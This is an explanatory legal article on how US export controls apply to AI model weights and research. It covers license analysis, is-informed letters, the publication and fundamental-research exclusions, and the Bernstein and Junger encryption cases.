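# Safe harbors in export controls on AI models: publication, research, red-teaming and deployment

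## When a transfer of AI technology needs an export license

Export controls restrict the sending of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries and to foreign people. Governments use them mainly to keep adversaries from getting weapons or the means to build or use them. In the United States, the State Department controls arms exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce oversees many AI sales because AI has both kinds of use (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

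The Commerce Department's power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and can require a company to obtain a license before it exports. The EAR deliberately leave a good deal uncontrolled, including published information and much university research. A rule is a safe harbor if conduct that meets its conditions needs no license and the government cannot later treat that conduct as a violation. Few of the areas the EAR leave uncontrolled fully meet that definition. AI developers were reminded of this in June 2026, when a letter from Commerce led Anthropic to take two models offline for every user.

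### The order of the questions

BIS's *Part 732* sets out the inquiry in 29 numbered steps. For most AI transfers they come down to five questions: whether the EAR cover the thing at all, whether it is on the control list, where it is going, who will receive it and for what use, and whether an exception applies. Suppose a company in California wants to send the weights of an unreleased model to a contractor in Brazil. (Weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, let anyone with enough computing power run it.)

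The company first checks whether the weights are "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *Part 734*, that term covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. It also covers some foreign-made items, such as those containing more than a set share of controlled US content, which is 10 or 25 percent by value depending on the destination. The Californian weights are clearly covered unless an exclusion applies. This gives BIS jurisdiction over them, but the company needs a license only if another part of the rules requires one.

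The next question is whether the item fits an entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry is classified as EAR99. Model weights had their own entry, ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 and never enforced. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in effect since November 19, 2026, formally rescinds the 2025 rule that created the entry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that this removed the entry. An ordinary model is therefore EAR99 today, unless some feature brings it under another entry, such as the one for encryption software. BIS can change that quickly through its 0Y521 series of temporary entries, which it uses to control items while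 it works out a lasting classification.

The same November rule amended Part 734 but appears to have left unchanged the sections that matter most here, which define publication, fundamental research, export and release. Those sections carry no amendment from 2025, so withdrawing the 2025 rule required no changes to them. The other changes that BIS lists in its summary concern chips and data centers.

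Destination matters most for listed items. Each ECCN gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination country on a chart. An X in the cell means the export needs a license, unless an exception applies. For an EAR99 item, the exporter skips the chart and checks the recipient and the use.

The EAR can also require a license for items that are not on the list. Ten "general prohibitions" impose the license requirements, and Prohibitions Four to Ten apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, unless BIS provides otherwise. They bar dealings with people who have lost their export privileges, exports to embargoed countries, and exports for certain end uses or to certain end users. The Californian company must therefore check whether its Brazilian contractor is on the Entity List,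 BIS's register of foreign parties subject to special license requirements. For now, it need not apply those requirements to an unlisted company merely because listed companies own half or more of it. A 2025 BIS rule would require this, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until January 10, 2027.

End-use rules can also apply after an item is delivered. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement also covers a data center that starts supplying this computing power later, even if its operator had no part in the original export.

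If one of these requirements applies, the last step is to check whether a license exception lifts it. If none does, BIS requires the exporter to get a license or not export. Our Californian company can probably send the file without a license or an exception, because its model is unlisted and its contractor and intended use are ordinary.

### Export, release, deemed export and foreign person

In the simplest case, an export is the sending of an item out of the United States by any method. A company that copies a weights file from the United States to a server in Frankfurt has exported it, even if the company owns the server.

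A release is the disclosure of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, either through an inspection that reveals it or in a spoken or written exchange. A researcher who explains an unpublished training method to a visitor from a laboratory in Seoul may release technology without handing over a file.

BIS treats a release to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". An example is an engineer on a work visa opening a weights file in a San Francisco office. BIS uses the country where the engineer most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

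A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people granted asylum. A German researcher with a green card, for example, is not a foreign person. An organization formed under foreign law, such as a German university's AI laboratory, is one. According to the University of Washington's guidance for research staff, *Deemed Export Rule*, the rule does not apply to green-card holders or protected individuals.

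These definitions don't settle whether weights count as technology, source code or object code, and now that 4E091 is gone, no entry written for weights does either. The distinction matters because deemed exports cover technology and source code, but BIS expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. A weights file is hardly source code in the usual sense, since no one can read it. BIS treated weights as technology in its 2025 rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 letter, reaches the same view, citing the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. That seems the better reading. But if a court thought weights were closer to object code, the engineer in San Francisco could open the file without any deemed export, while emailing it to London would still be an export.

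With hosted access, users send prompts over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's servers. It is disputed whether this releases anything. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model.

BIS's rule on encrypted files is clearer. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets a federal standard (or is at least as effective) and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. So a laboratory can keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland. But anyone who passes on a password or decryption key, knowing that this will cause an unauthorized release, needs the same authorization as for the technology itself.

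### Exclusions, unlisted items and license exceptions

"We don't need a license" can rest on quite different grounds, and they do not hold up equally well.

An exclusion is the strongest safe harbor because it puts the item outside the EAR altogether, so most of the rules described above don't apply. Exclusions cover published software and technology, the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, patents, and material taught in a university's catalog courses. The EAR allow an exporter to send published information even to an embargoed country, though Treasury sanctions may separately restrict the transfer.

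An exclusion can stop applying when the facts change. If a laboratory decides to keep its research results proprietary, for example, those results become subject to the EAR from then on. BIS can also rewrite the exclusions. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, and in 2020 BIS made certain files for making firearms subject to the EAR even when they are posted online. ECRA lets BIS make such changes without first inviting public comment, so an exclusion protects a company well against a decision aimed at it alone but less well against a new rule.

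The owner of an unlisted (EAR99) item has no conditions to meet and nothing to file before most exports. But as Cremean notes, an unlisted US-origin item is still subject to the end-use and end-user controls. BIS has also not promised to leave unlisted items unrestricted. Access to Anthropic's two models was under no export restriction until Commerce imposed one in June 2026.

A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying for a license. Its conditions are in writing, so a careful company can keep records showing that it met them. But the exporter must meet every condition, some exceptions carry reporting duties, and section 740.2 of the EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice. Exceptions also rarely overcome Prohibitions Four to Ten, though BIS allows parts of one, called TSU, to overcome the end-use prohibition for such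 things as operating instructions and software updates. Exceptions can also be lost when policy changes, as when the November rule removed several that the 2025 rule had created and kept one, for the manufacture of advanced chips.

For someone planning a project that will last years, whether an exclusion applies matters more than whether an item is unlisted or covered by an exception, because BIS has a tool that lets it change a single company's position overnight.

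### How is-informed letters work

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells an individual company that it now needs a license for transactions that previously didn't need one. The name comes from Part 744 of the EAR, where many end-use rules apply either when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or when BIS "informs" it of an unacceptable risk of one. Once the company has the letter, it needs the license even if it knows nothing about the risk or doesn't agree that the risk exists.

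BIS does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often before imposing public restrictions. The letters suit the agency because they let it stop a particular sale quickly, while a general rule can take months to write.

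A letter under Part 744 creates an end-use requirement, so it applies to EAR99 items as well as listed ones. License exceptions generally do not overcome the end-use prohibition, so an exporter that has relied on one for years may have to stop using it on the day the letter arrives.

A letter cannot bring an excluded item into the EAR, because the export requirements in Part 744 apply only to items "subject to the EAR". This is the main reason for calling exclusions the strongest ground. A letter about foreign-made items comes closest to extending the EAR's reach. BIS may tell a company that particular products made abroad are subject to the EAR, but only under the existing rules on goods made with US technology. Only two named officials can give or direct that notice, and if they give it orally, they must follow with a signed one within two working days. A company cannot use the lack of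 a notice as a defense.

Even when an item is "outside the EAR", US persons are still bound by Prohibition Seven, which covers their activities. It forbids them to support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs, or certain foreign military-intelligence users, even when the item involved is wholly foreign or already public. BIS therefore tells US persons with publicly available technology to check Prohibition Seven before going ahead. Section 744.6 also allows individual notices about such support. Posting weights for the whole world is very different from supporting a particular weapons program, but a contract to help a foreign missile bureau run those same public weights could well count as support.

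A letter also has to concern something that the EAR regulate, which for most AI companies means an export, a reexport (a transfer from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country. BIS can decide that an export is too risky, but it cannot use a letter to treat a transaction as an export if the transaction falls outside the definitions. Much of the argument over the June 2026 order depends on this limit.

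### Penalties and the standard of liability

Civil liability under the EAR is generally strict, so Commerce can penalize a company that breaks the rules through an honest mistake about these distinctions. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an earlier export statute allowed civil penalties without proof of knowledge, and BIS has kept to that approach.

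Section 1760 of ECRA allows a civil fine for each violation of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that licensed its weights to a foreign customer for $50 million without the required export license could be fined up to $100 million. Commerce can also revoke licenses and issue an order denying the company the right to export. That order may do the most harm, because Prohibition Four bars others from dealing with the company in ways the order forbids, and no license exception applies. Willful violations also carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

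Business partners are also at risk, because Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction, including by providing financing or other services, knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A cloud provider that learns its customer is sharing controlled files unlawfully risks violating the prohibition itself if it continues to provide the service.

Knowledge does matter for some of the underlying rules, especially those on end use. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a company may rely on what its customer tells it, and has no general duty to investigate, if nothing suspicious comes to its attention. If there is a red flag, such as an order that makes no sense for that buyer, the company must inquire. It must not deliberately avoid learning unfavorable facts. The guidance resembles a safe harbor, but BIS states in the same document that the guidance does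 not change or interpret the EAR.

### Asking BIS in advance

A company that wants more certainty can put a question to BIS, in one of two forms.

A company can file a classification request to find out where an item belongs on the control list. It describes up to six items in technical detail, proposes an ECCN and explains its reasoning. BIS must reply with either an ECCN or EAR99, and has set itself a limit of 14 calendar days. The company may instead classify the item itself, but if it misclassifies it, it still needs any license that the correct classification requires.

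An advisory opinion can address almost any other question about the EAR. A company can write to BIS to ask whether a planned transaction needs a license, or whether BIS would be likely to grant one. BIS has 30 calendar days to answer. It has issued advisory opinions on cloud computing, and the industry has relied on them since.

Both have limited legal effect. If BIS replies that it would probably grant a license, it is not bound to do so. A classification is also not a US government finding that the item is subject to the EAR. BIS (2010) wrote that limit into the regulations to stop exporters from using its replies as proof that no other agency had jurisdiction. But BIS also describes a classification reply as telling the applicant "whether or not the item is subject to" the EAR. The two statements are consistent if the reply gives BIS's view of its own rules and leaves the State Department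 free to claim the item as a weapon. Still, a classification will not give a company a binding ruling that its model is outside the EAR.

More important for AI, section 748.3, which sets out both procedures, does not protect an applicant who follows BIS's answer if BIS later changes its mind. BIS could correctly classify an item as EAR99 and still send an is-informed letter about it the next day.

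The procedures also fit poorly with how AI companies mostly do business. An applicant asking whether a transaction needs a license must supply all available information on the parties and the end use. This is easy for one shipment to one factory, but a company with millions of users on a hosted model can describe them only in general terms. The company may also change the model several times while they are using it, so even a prompt answer may apply to an earlier version.

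The 2025 rule let developers ask BIS to confirm that an AI model fell below the computing threshold in ECCN 4E091, which depended partly on how capable the best published models were. That entry is gone, so there is nothing left to confirm. Section 748.3 still offers a procedure for certain parts, components and software. BIS confirms that an item is not "specially designed" for a controlled use only if the Commerce, State and Defense Departments all agree, which takes more effort but gives the exporter a more dependable answer. No equivalent exists for a developer who wants to know, before release, whether a model needs an export license.

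## Publishing source code and model weights

The EAR exclude published software and technology, so a developer can avoid export licensing by publishing. It is not fully settled whether this works for AI models, and much of what people believe about it comes from a 1990s dispute over encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. For several years the US government required a license to put encryption programs on the internet. Two appeals courts considered whether it could, and the government rewrote the rules before either case had ended.

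### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996, the State Department licensed encryption software under the regulations it used for weapons. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper with equations and in two C programs, and he later wrote English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export the paper, the programs or the instructions.

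The government was mainly worried about losing intelligence. A State Department official told the court that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information the United States needed, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could also use it.

Bernstein sued in February 1995. While the case was pending, President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules for them under the EAR. The rules treated encryption differently from all other software. Posting encryption source code online counted as an export if a foreigner could access it. A printed book of source code needed no license, but the same code on a floppy disk did, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

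### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She then found that the State Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In August 1997 she found the same of the Commerce Department's rules. On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one.

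The panel objected first to how much discretion the officials had. They could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no more specific standard.

The court then had to decide whether source code was expression. Cryptographers had testified that they write source code to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations, and that colleagues can compile the code and test it. The government answered that code can control a computer without conveying anything to a person. The judges rejected this argument because source code does nothing until a compiler translates it into object code, and because programmers write it for other people to read. More important, they did not accept that "even one drop" of direct functionality could cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have.

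The remaining issue was the licensing procedure. A licensing scheme for speech can survive if it has the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): a short, fixed time limit, quick review by a court, and a censor who must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The export rules had a 90-day limit, but it no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President. The rules also set no firm limit for internal appeals and allowed no judicial review of the final decision. The panel called the *Freedman* safeguards a "First Amendment safe harbor" for the government, and the export rules did not qualify for it.

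The decision covered only encryption software in source code form, as cryptographers use it. The court did not regard all software as expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger bench and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. He lost in 2003 because the judge found that he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

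The best-known opinion supporting the idea that code is speech, from the Ninth Circuit, is not binding precedent. This matters for AI because most of the large US developers are in California, which is in that circuit.

### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University that covered encryption. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but would need a license for the electronic version if it contained listed encryption software. He had already sued in August 1996, and he lost in July 1998. The trial judge wrote that source code is "purely functional". He reasoned that a recipe tells a cook what to do, but source code does the encrypting itself, like circuitry embedded in a telephone. He acknowledged that exporting code might occasionally communicate something.

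The Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed the trial judge in *Junger v. Daley* on April 4, 2000. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They did not strike down the export rules. They thought a court should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it, and they left the trial judge to decide whether Junger could challenge the amended rules.

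*Junger* is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. It establishes that source code is speech but leaves open how much the government may regulate it.

Model weights are harder to defend on First Amendment grounds than source code. Nobody writes them or can read them as a programmer reads C, so the main argument in *Bernstein* does not apply well to them. A weights file also looks much like the telephone circuit in the trial judge's analogy in *Junger*. But researchers exchange weights to study how models work and to check each other's results, and a musical score is protected even though few people can read it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

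### How encryption source code left the EAR

The rules of 2000 let people post encryption source code without waiting for a license, as long as they emailed the government the code's internet address or a copy. This was a license exception, and the code was not yet excluded from the EAR. The version of section 734.7 in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) kept encryption software subject to the EAR "even when publicly available". The official questions and answers on publication in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) did not apply to encryption software either. The exception, called TSU, still covered public encryption source code as late as August 2016, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology and software* (2016).

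In September 2016, BIS removed published encryption source code from the EAR, but only if the publisher still sent the notification email. In 2021 it dropped that requirement for most code. Section 742.15(b) now requires the email only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. Publicly available compiled encryption software is also outside the EAR if its source code meets the same terms.

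BIS therefore adopted the full exclusion by regulation, seventeen years after the Ninth Circuit panel's ruling. It could also repeal the exclusion by regulation, and a developer who objected would have only *Junger* and a withdrawn opinion to rely on.

### What counts as published

The general exclusion is in section 734.7 of the EAR. Under the current text (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The item must be available to everyone, not just to a chosen group, and recipients must be free to pass it on.

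BIS's list of ways to publish includes subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference open to the interested public, and posting on a public website. The list opens with "such as", so other ways may count.

The last entry on the list protects some work that is not public yet. An author may send a manuscript, dataset, formula, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research or the organizers of an open conference. The author must intend the information to become public if it is accepted.

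In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), BIS advised a seller that its software and databases counted as publicly available if the price did not exceed the cost of production and distribution. The current section has no price ceiling and no condition about who does the publishing. If a thief posts a company's weights, the theft and any earlier transfer abroad may well be unlawful, but on a plain reading the posted file is published just as if the company had posted it.

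Two kinds of published material remain controlled: encryption software that does not meet the terms above, and files posted online for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, that are ready to go straight into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The gun-file rule is the closest precedent for an attempt to control public weights, because BIS decided that whether a file was ready to use mattered more than whether it was public. Weights that load directly into standard software would be an obvious candidate for the same treatment, though BIS would have to add a new paragraph to the regulations.

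### A paper, training code and four sets of weights

Once a research paper is on an open preprint site, it is outside the EAR, and its authors can discuss its contents with anyone. The exclusion covers only what they published. If they left out the data-filtering steps that made the method work, explaining those steps to a foreign visitor releases unpublished technology and may require a license.

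Training code in a public repository is also straightforward. Some open-source licenses require anyone who redistributes the code to keep the same terms, but in practice such code has still counted as published. The developer should check whether the code contains encryption functions of its own, because the special conditions apply if these put it under the encryption entry.

**Weights under an open license.** A permissive license such as MIT lets anyone use, change and share the weights. If the download page is open to the public, the weights meet every condition of the exclusion, assuming that weights are technology or software. The exclusion also matters for foreign models, because a copy on an American server is in the United States and would otherwise be subject to the EAR.

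**Weights under a license that restricts use.** Many developers let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses, such as weapons work. Section 734.7 covers restrictions on dissemination, so a ban on some uses should not stop the weights from counting as published if recipients can still pass them on. Weights clearly don't count as published if the license forbids recipients to share them. Licenses that allow sharing under some conditions are less clear. A license that allows redistribution only to people who accept the same terms is probably acceptable, because it resembles the open-source licenses just mentioned. One that allows redistribution only within certain countries probably isn't, because it limits who may receive the weights.

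The download page can also keep a release from counting as published under section 734.7. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a guide for its researchers, describes the standard as a website the public can reach "with no access controls". A page that admits everyone who fills in a form might still qualify, but one where staff review the forms and reject some almost certainly would not.

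**Weights shared with a closed group.** A laboratory that sends a model to twelve partner institutions under a confidentiality agreement has not published it. The pre-publication rule might help if the laboratory were submitting the weights for review and meant to release them on acceptance, but the rule was written for manuscripts and would be weak legal support for sharing a frontier model. Today the laboratory can usually send the weights anyway, because ordinary weights are not on any control list. If BIS listed them again, the laboratory would need a license or an exception for each foreign partner.

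**Modified weights.** If a company downloads a public model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private, the new weights are unpublished even though the original is still published. They are subject to the EAR like any other private file, even if they differ only slightly from the public version.

(Letting the public use a model over the internet while keeping its weights private is another matter. Some have argued that Fable was "published" in that sense.)

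### Whether weights are technology or software

Section 734.7 covers only technology and software, so a file that is neither does not count as published, however many people have it. The EAR define software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights contain no instructions, only numbers that a separate program multiplies and adds. Technology is a better fit, because the EAR define it as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and a model cannot run without its weights.

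BIS took the same view in its 2025 rule. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (Mince, 2025) describes the rule's controls on weights as covering only the most advanced closed-weight models, so they did not apply to published weights. BIS could hardly license weights as technology and then deny that they were technology when a developer posted them. A court that classified weights as software would reach the same result, since the exclusion covers both technology and software. The classification would matter mainly if BIS wrote a new exception to the exclusion that applied to only one of the two.

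### Whether the first upload is an export

Model weights are subject to the EAR until the developer publishes them. If uploading the weights counts as an export, the developer might need a license to publish them, even though no license would be needed afterward.

The wording gives BIS some basis to argue that the initial posting of a file is itself an export. Technology is published when it "has been made available", which suggests that the exclusion begins only afterwards, and the general definition of an export covers sending an item out of the country by any method. A developer who posts a file publicly also knows that foreigners will download it.

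The better reading is that posting needs no license. BIS lists posting on the internet as a way to publish, and the exclusion would be nearly useless if developers needed permission first. The 1996 encryption rules support this reading. Commerce made internet posting count as an export by broadening the definition for encryption software specifically, which it would have had little reason to do if the ordinary definition already covered posting.

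While weights are unlisted, this question matters little in practice. It would become urgent if BIS sent a developer an is-informed letter shortly before a release. The letter could validly require a license to export the weights, because they would still be unpublished, and the developer would have to decide whether to post them relying on an argument that no court has accepted. Civil liability is strict, so the developer could be fined even if it honestly believed the argument.

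A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the weights before any copy goes to a foreign server or company. If it uploads the file to a server in the United States and opens the page to everyone at once, the first foreigner to download it receives something already public. But if it copies the weights to a mirror site in Frankfurt the day before, or gives a foreign cloud company an early copy for the launch, it has exported unpublished weights, even if it plans to publish them the next morning.

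### What controls can still do after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them, and BIS largely does too. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at that stage, but only if they shift from the weights to points where the government still has some control: the things people need to use the weights, the companies involved, and the model's outputs.

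Computing power is the most promising thing to control. Anyone can download a large model, but running it for many users, or training it further, takes a lot of advanced chips. Seven weeks after Khawam's essay, BIS tightened its control over those chips with the November rule. The rule limits data centers that serve Chinese companies, and those already supplying these companies with large amounts of computing power have 90 days to get a license. It also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer is a US company that meets certain reporting requirements. These controls apply whether or not a model's weights are secret. They do little about small models, though, or about users who need only a few chips, which may be enough for some of the most worrying misuse.

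The government can also act against a company. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. The dispute was over distillation, copying a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of queries. White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this with export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*. A designation would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips and software, but it would not remove Moonshot's models from anyone's computer. Moonshot could also still download American open-weight models without violating the EAR, because the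 regulations don't cover published items.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* raises the possibility that export rules also apply to a model's output, separately from its weights. If a public model gave an engineer detailed, unpublished technology for a missile component, the engineer might need a license to send that technology abroad, even though anyone could freely download the model. This would be very hard to police because the government would rarely know about the exchange.

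### Arguments over keeping the exclusion

The exclusion has a great practical advantage because it is easy to apply. A developer can tell whether a web page is public, and a student abroad can tell that a file on it is free to download. They could answer few other questions under the EAR without a lawyer. Scientists also depend on the exclusion to study the internals of open-weight models, retrain them and publish their findings without asking the developer or their government.

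Licensing would damage open publication even if BIS granted most applications. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that chip exporters can check their customers reasonably well, but that requiring such checks for open models would end open access and still miss anyone who misused a model inside the United States. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that this is why agencies have mostly declined to impose them.

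The availability of foreign models strengthens that case. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. If BIS had stopped American developers from publishing comparable models, foreign users would still have had many alternatives. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* draws a comparison with open-source cryptography and asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily.

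The comparison with cryptography has limits. Bernstein's code gave its readers an idea and a tool that mainly protected the user's messages, whereas a downloaded frontier model provides a finished capability that may have taken an enormous amount of computing power to develop and that people can use without understanding how it works. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can get around built-in safeguards, for example by training the model a little further. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can restrict a hosted model the same day, but can do nothing about existing copies of an open one.

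Companies might also publish model weights to escape export controls. Suppose BIS listed advanced weights again, and a laboratory needed a license to sell its model to a customer in Dubai. Under section 734.7, the laboratory could publish the weights for anyone to download, including that customer, without a license. Most laboratories would not do this, because they would be giving away what they sell. But a company that makes its money from chips or cloud services has less reason to hold back, because it benefits when more people run models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a similar case outside export law, in which the government left open-weight models out of its risk review, apparently in part because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

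Irreversibility is the strongest of these objections, but it does not justify a general license requirement. The dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control* accepts it as the best argument for restricting an open release, but would let the government block one only on extraordinary evidence, and only where product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Most open models fall far short of that standard. If a particular kind of model met it, and foreign developers did not already offer an equivalent, BIS could exclude that kind from section 734.7 by name, as it did with gun files. Developers would then know about the restriction before they published, the only time a control on the weights themselves can work.

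## University research and foreign collaborators

Researchers share most of their work long before they publish it, by showing unfinished results to students, sending code to colleagues abroad and discussing failed experiments in group meetings. If a foreign person takes part, any of these exchanges could be an export or a deemed export of unpublished technology. The EAR's fundamental research exclusion puts most of these exchanges outside the rules, as long as the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions that could prevent publication. The exclusion does not cover everything researchers work with, which matters for AI because academics often study companies' unreleased models.

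### From a Cold War directive to an export rule

The exclusion grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s over how much the Soviet Union was learning from American laboratories. Intelligence studies had found that Eastern Bloc agencies were targeting university research, among other things. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel concluded that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication.

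President Reagan largely accepted that view in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a White House directive usually known as NSDD-189. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research, the government was to classify it. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding a grant, so a scientist would usually know at the start whether a project was secret.

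NSDD-189 ruled out restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which left room for controls under other laws, including the export control statutes. Academics welcomed the directive, according to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but the article also pointed to a loophole in the text and in the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers. The directive is still in force, as Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) notes. However, whether a foreign student may see a particular file depends on the export rules.

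Section 734.8 of the EAR contains the same idea. BIS gave the section its present wording in 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, partly to bring its terms closer to those of the State Department's arms export rules. NSDD-189 dealt with federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, but section 734.8 has no condition about who pays for the research or where it takes place, so a company's research team can qualify if it works as openly as a university group.

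### What counts as fundamental research

The current text, BIS's *“Technology” or “Software” That Arises During, or Results From, Fundamental Research*, defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software that come out of such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them.

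Much academic machine learning easily qualifies for the research safe harbor because researchers in the field routinely post their papers and code. A company's work on its next commercial model does not qualify as easily, because the company will usually keep the important results to itself, even if one engineer hopes to write a paper about the work.

Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies for the exclusion even if no journal ever accepts it. The exclusion also covers technology that "arises during" the research, so a student from India can look at training results, and a professor can email them to a co-author in Seoul, months before anyone has written a draft.

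If a group intends to publish only some of its results, the exclusion covers only those results. Suppose a university group trains a model that turns out to be good at designing toxins, and it decides to publish the paper but never the weights. Once it makes that decision, the weights become subject to the EAR, even though its motive is safety rather than profit. The group loses its strongest protection for the weights, though it would not necessarily need a license to share them with a foreign colleague, since ordinary weights are unlisted.

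The fundamental research exclusion never covers equipment. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, the federal laboratory's guidance for its staff, limits the exclusion to technical data. A professor who ships a server of advanced chips to a partner in Shanghai cannot rely on it, even if they plan to publish openly.

Under a BIS note to section 734.8, the fundamental research exclusion also does not apply to technology or software subject to the EAR that someone releases so that the research can take place. If a chip company lends a group its unpublished design files, those files remain controlled as before, and only what the group learns for itself can qualify. The pre-publication rule for manuscripts would rarely help a company that wants to keep its model secret.

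### When a sponsor's review ends the exclusion

Companies that fund research usually want to read the results before publication, and BIS allows this within limits. A sponsor can review a paper solely to make sure it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. A review to protect patent rights is also acceptable if it delays publication only temporarily. Scientists who work for federal agencies or federally funded research centers can go through their employer's review system.

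The exclusion no longer applies if the sponsor can do more than that. Suppose a company pays for a study of how easily users can bypass its model's safety training with prompts, and the contract lets the company block any paper it considers damaging. The researchers have accepted a restriction on publication, so their results are subject to the EAR even if the company never uses its veto. This is true even if they work at a university and fully expect to publish.

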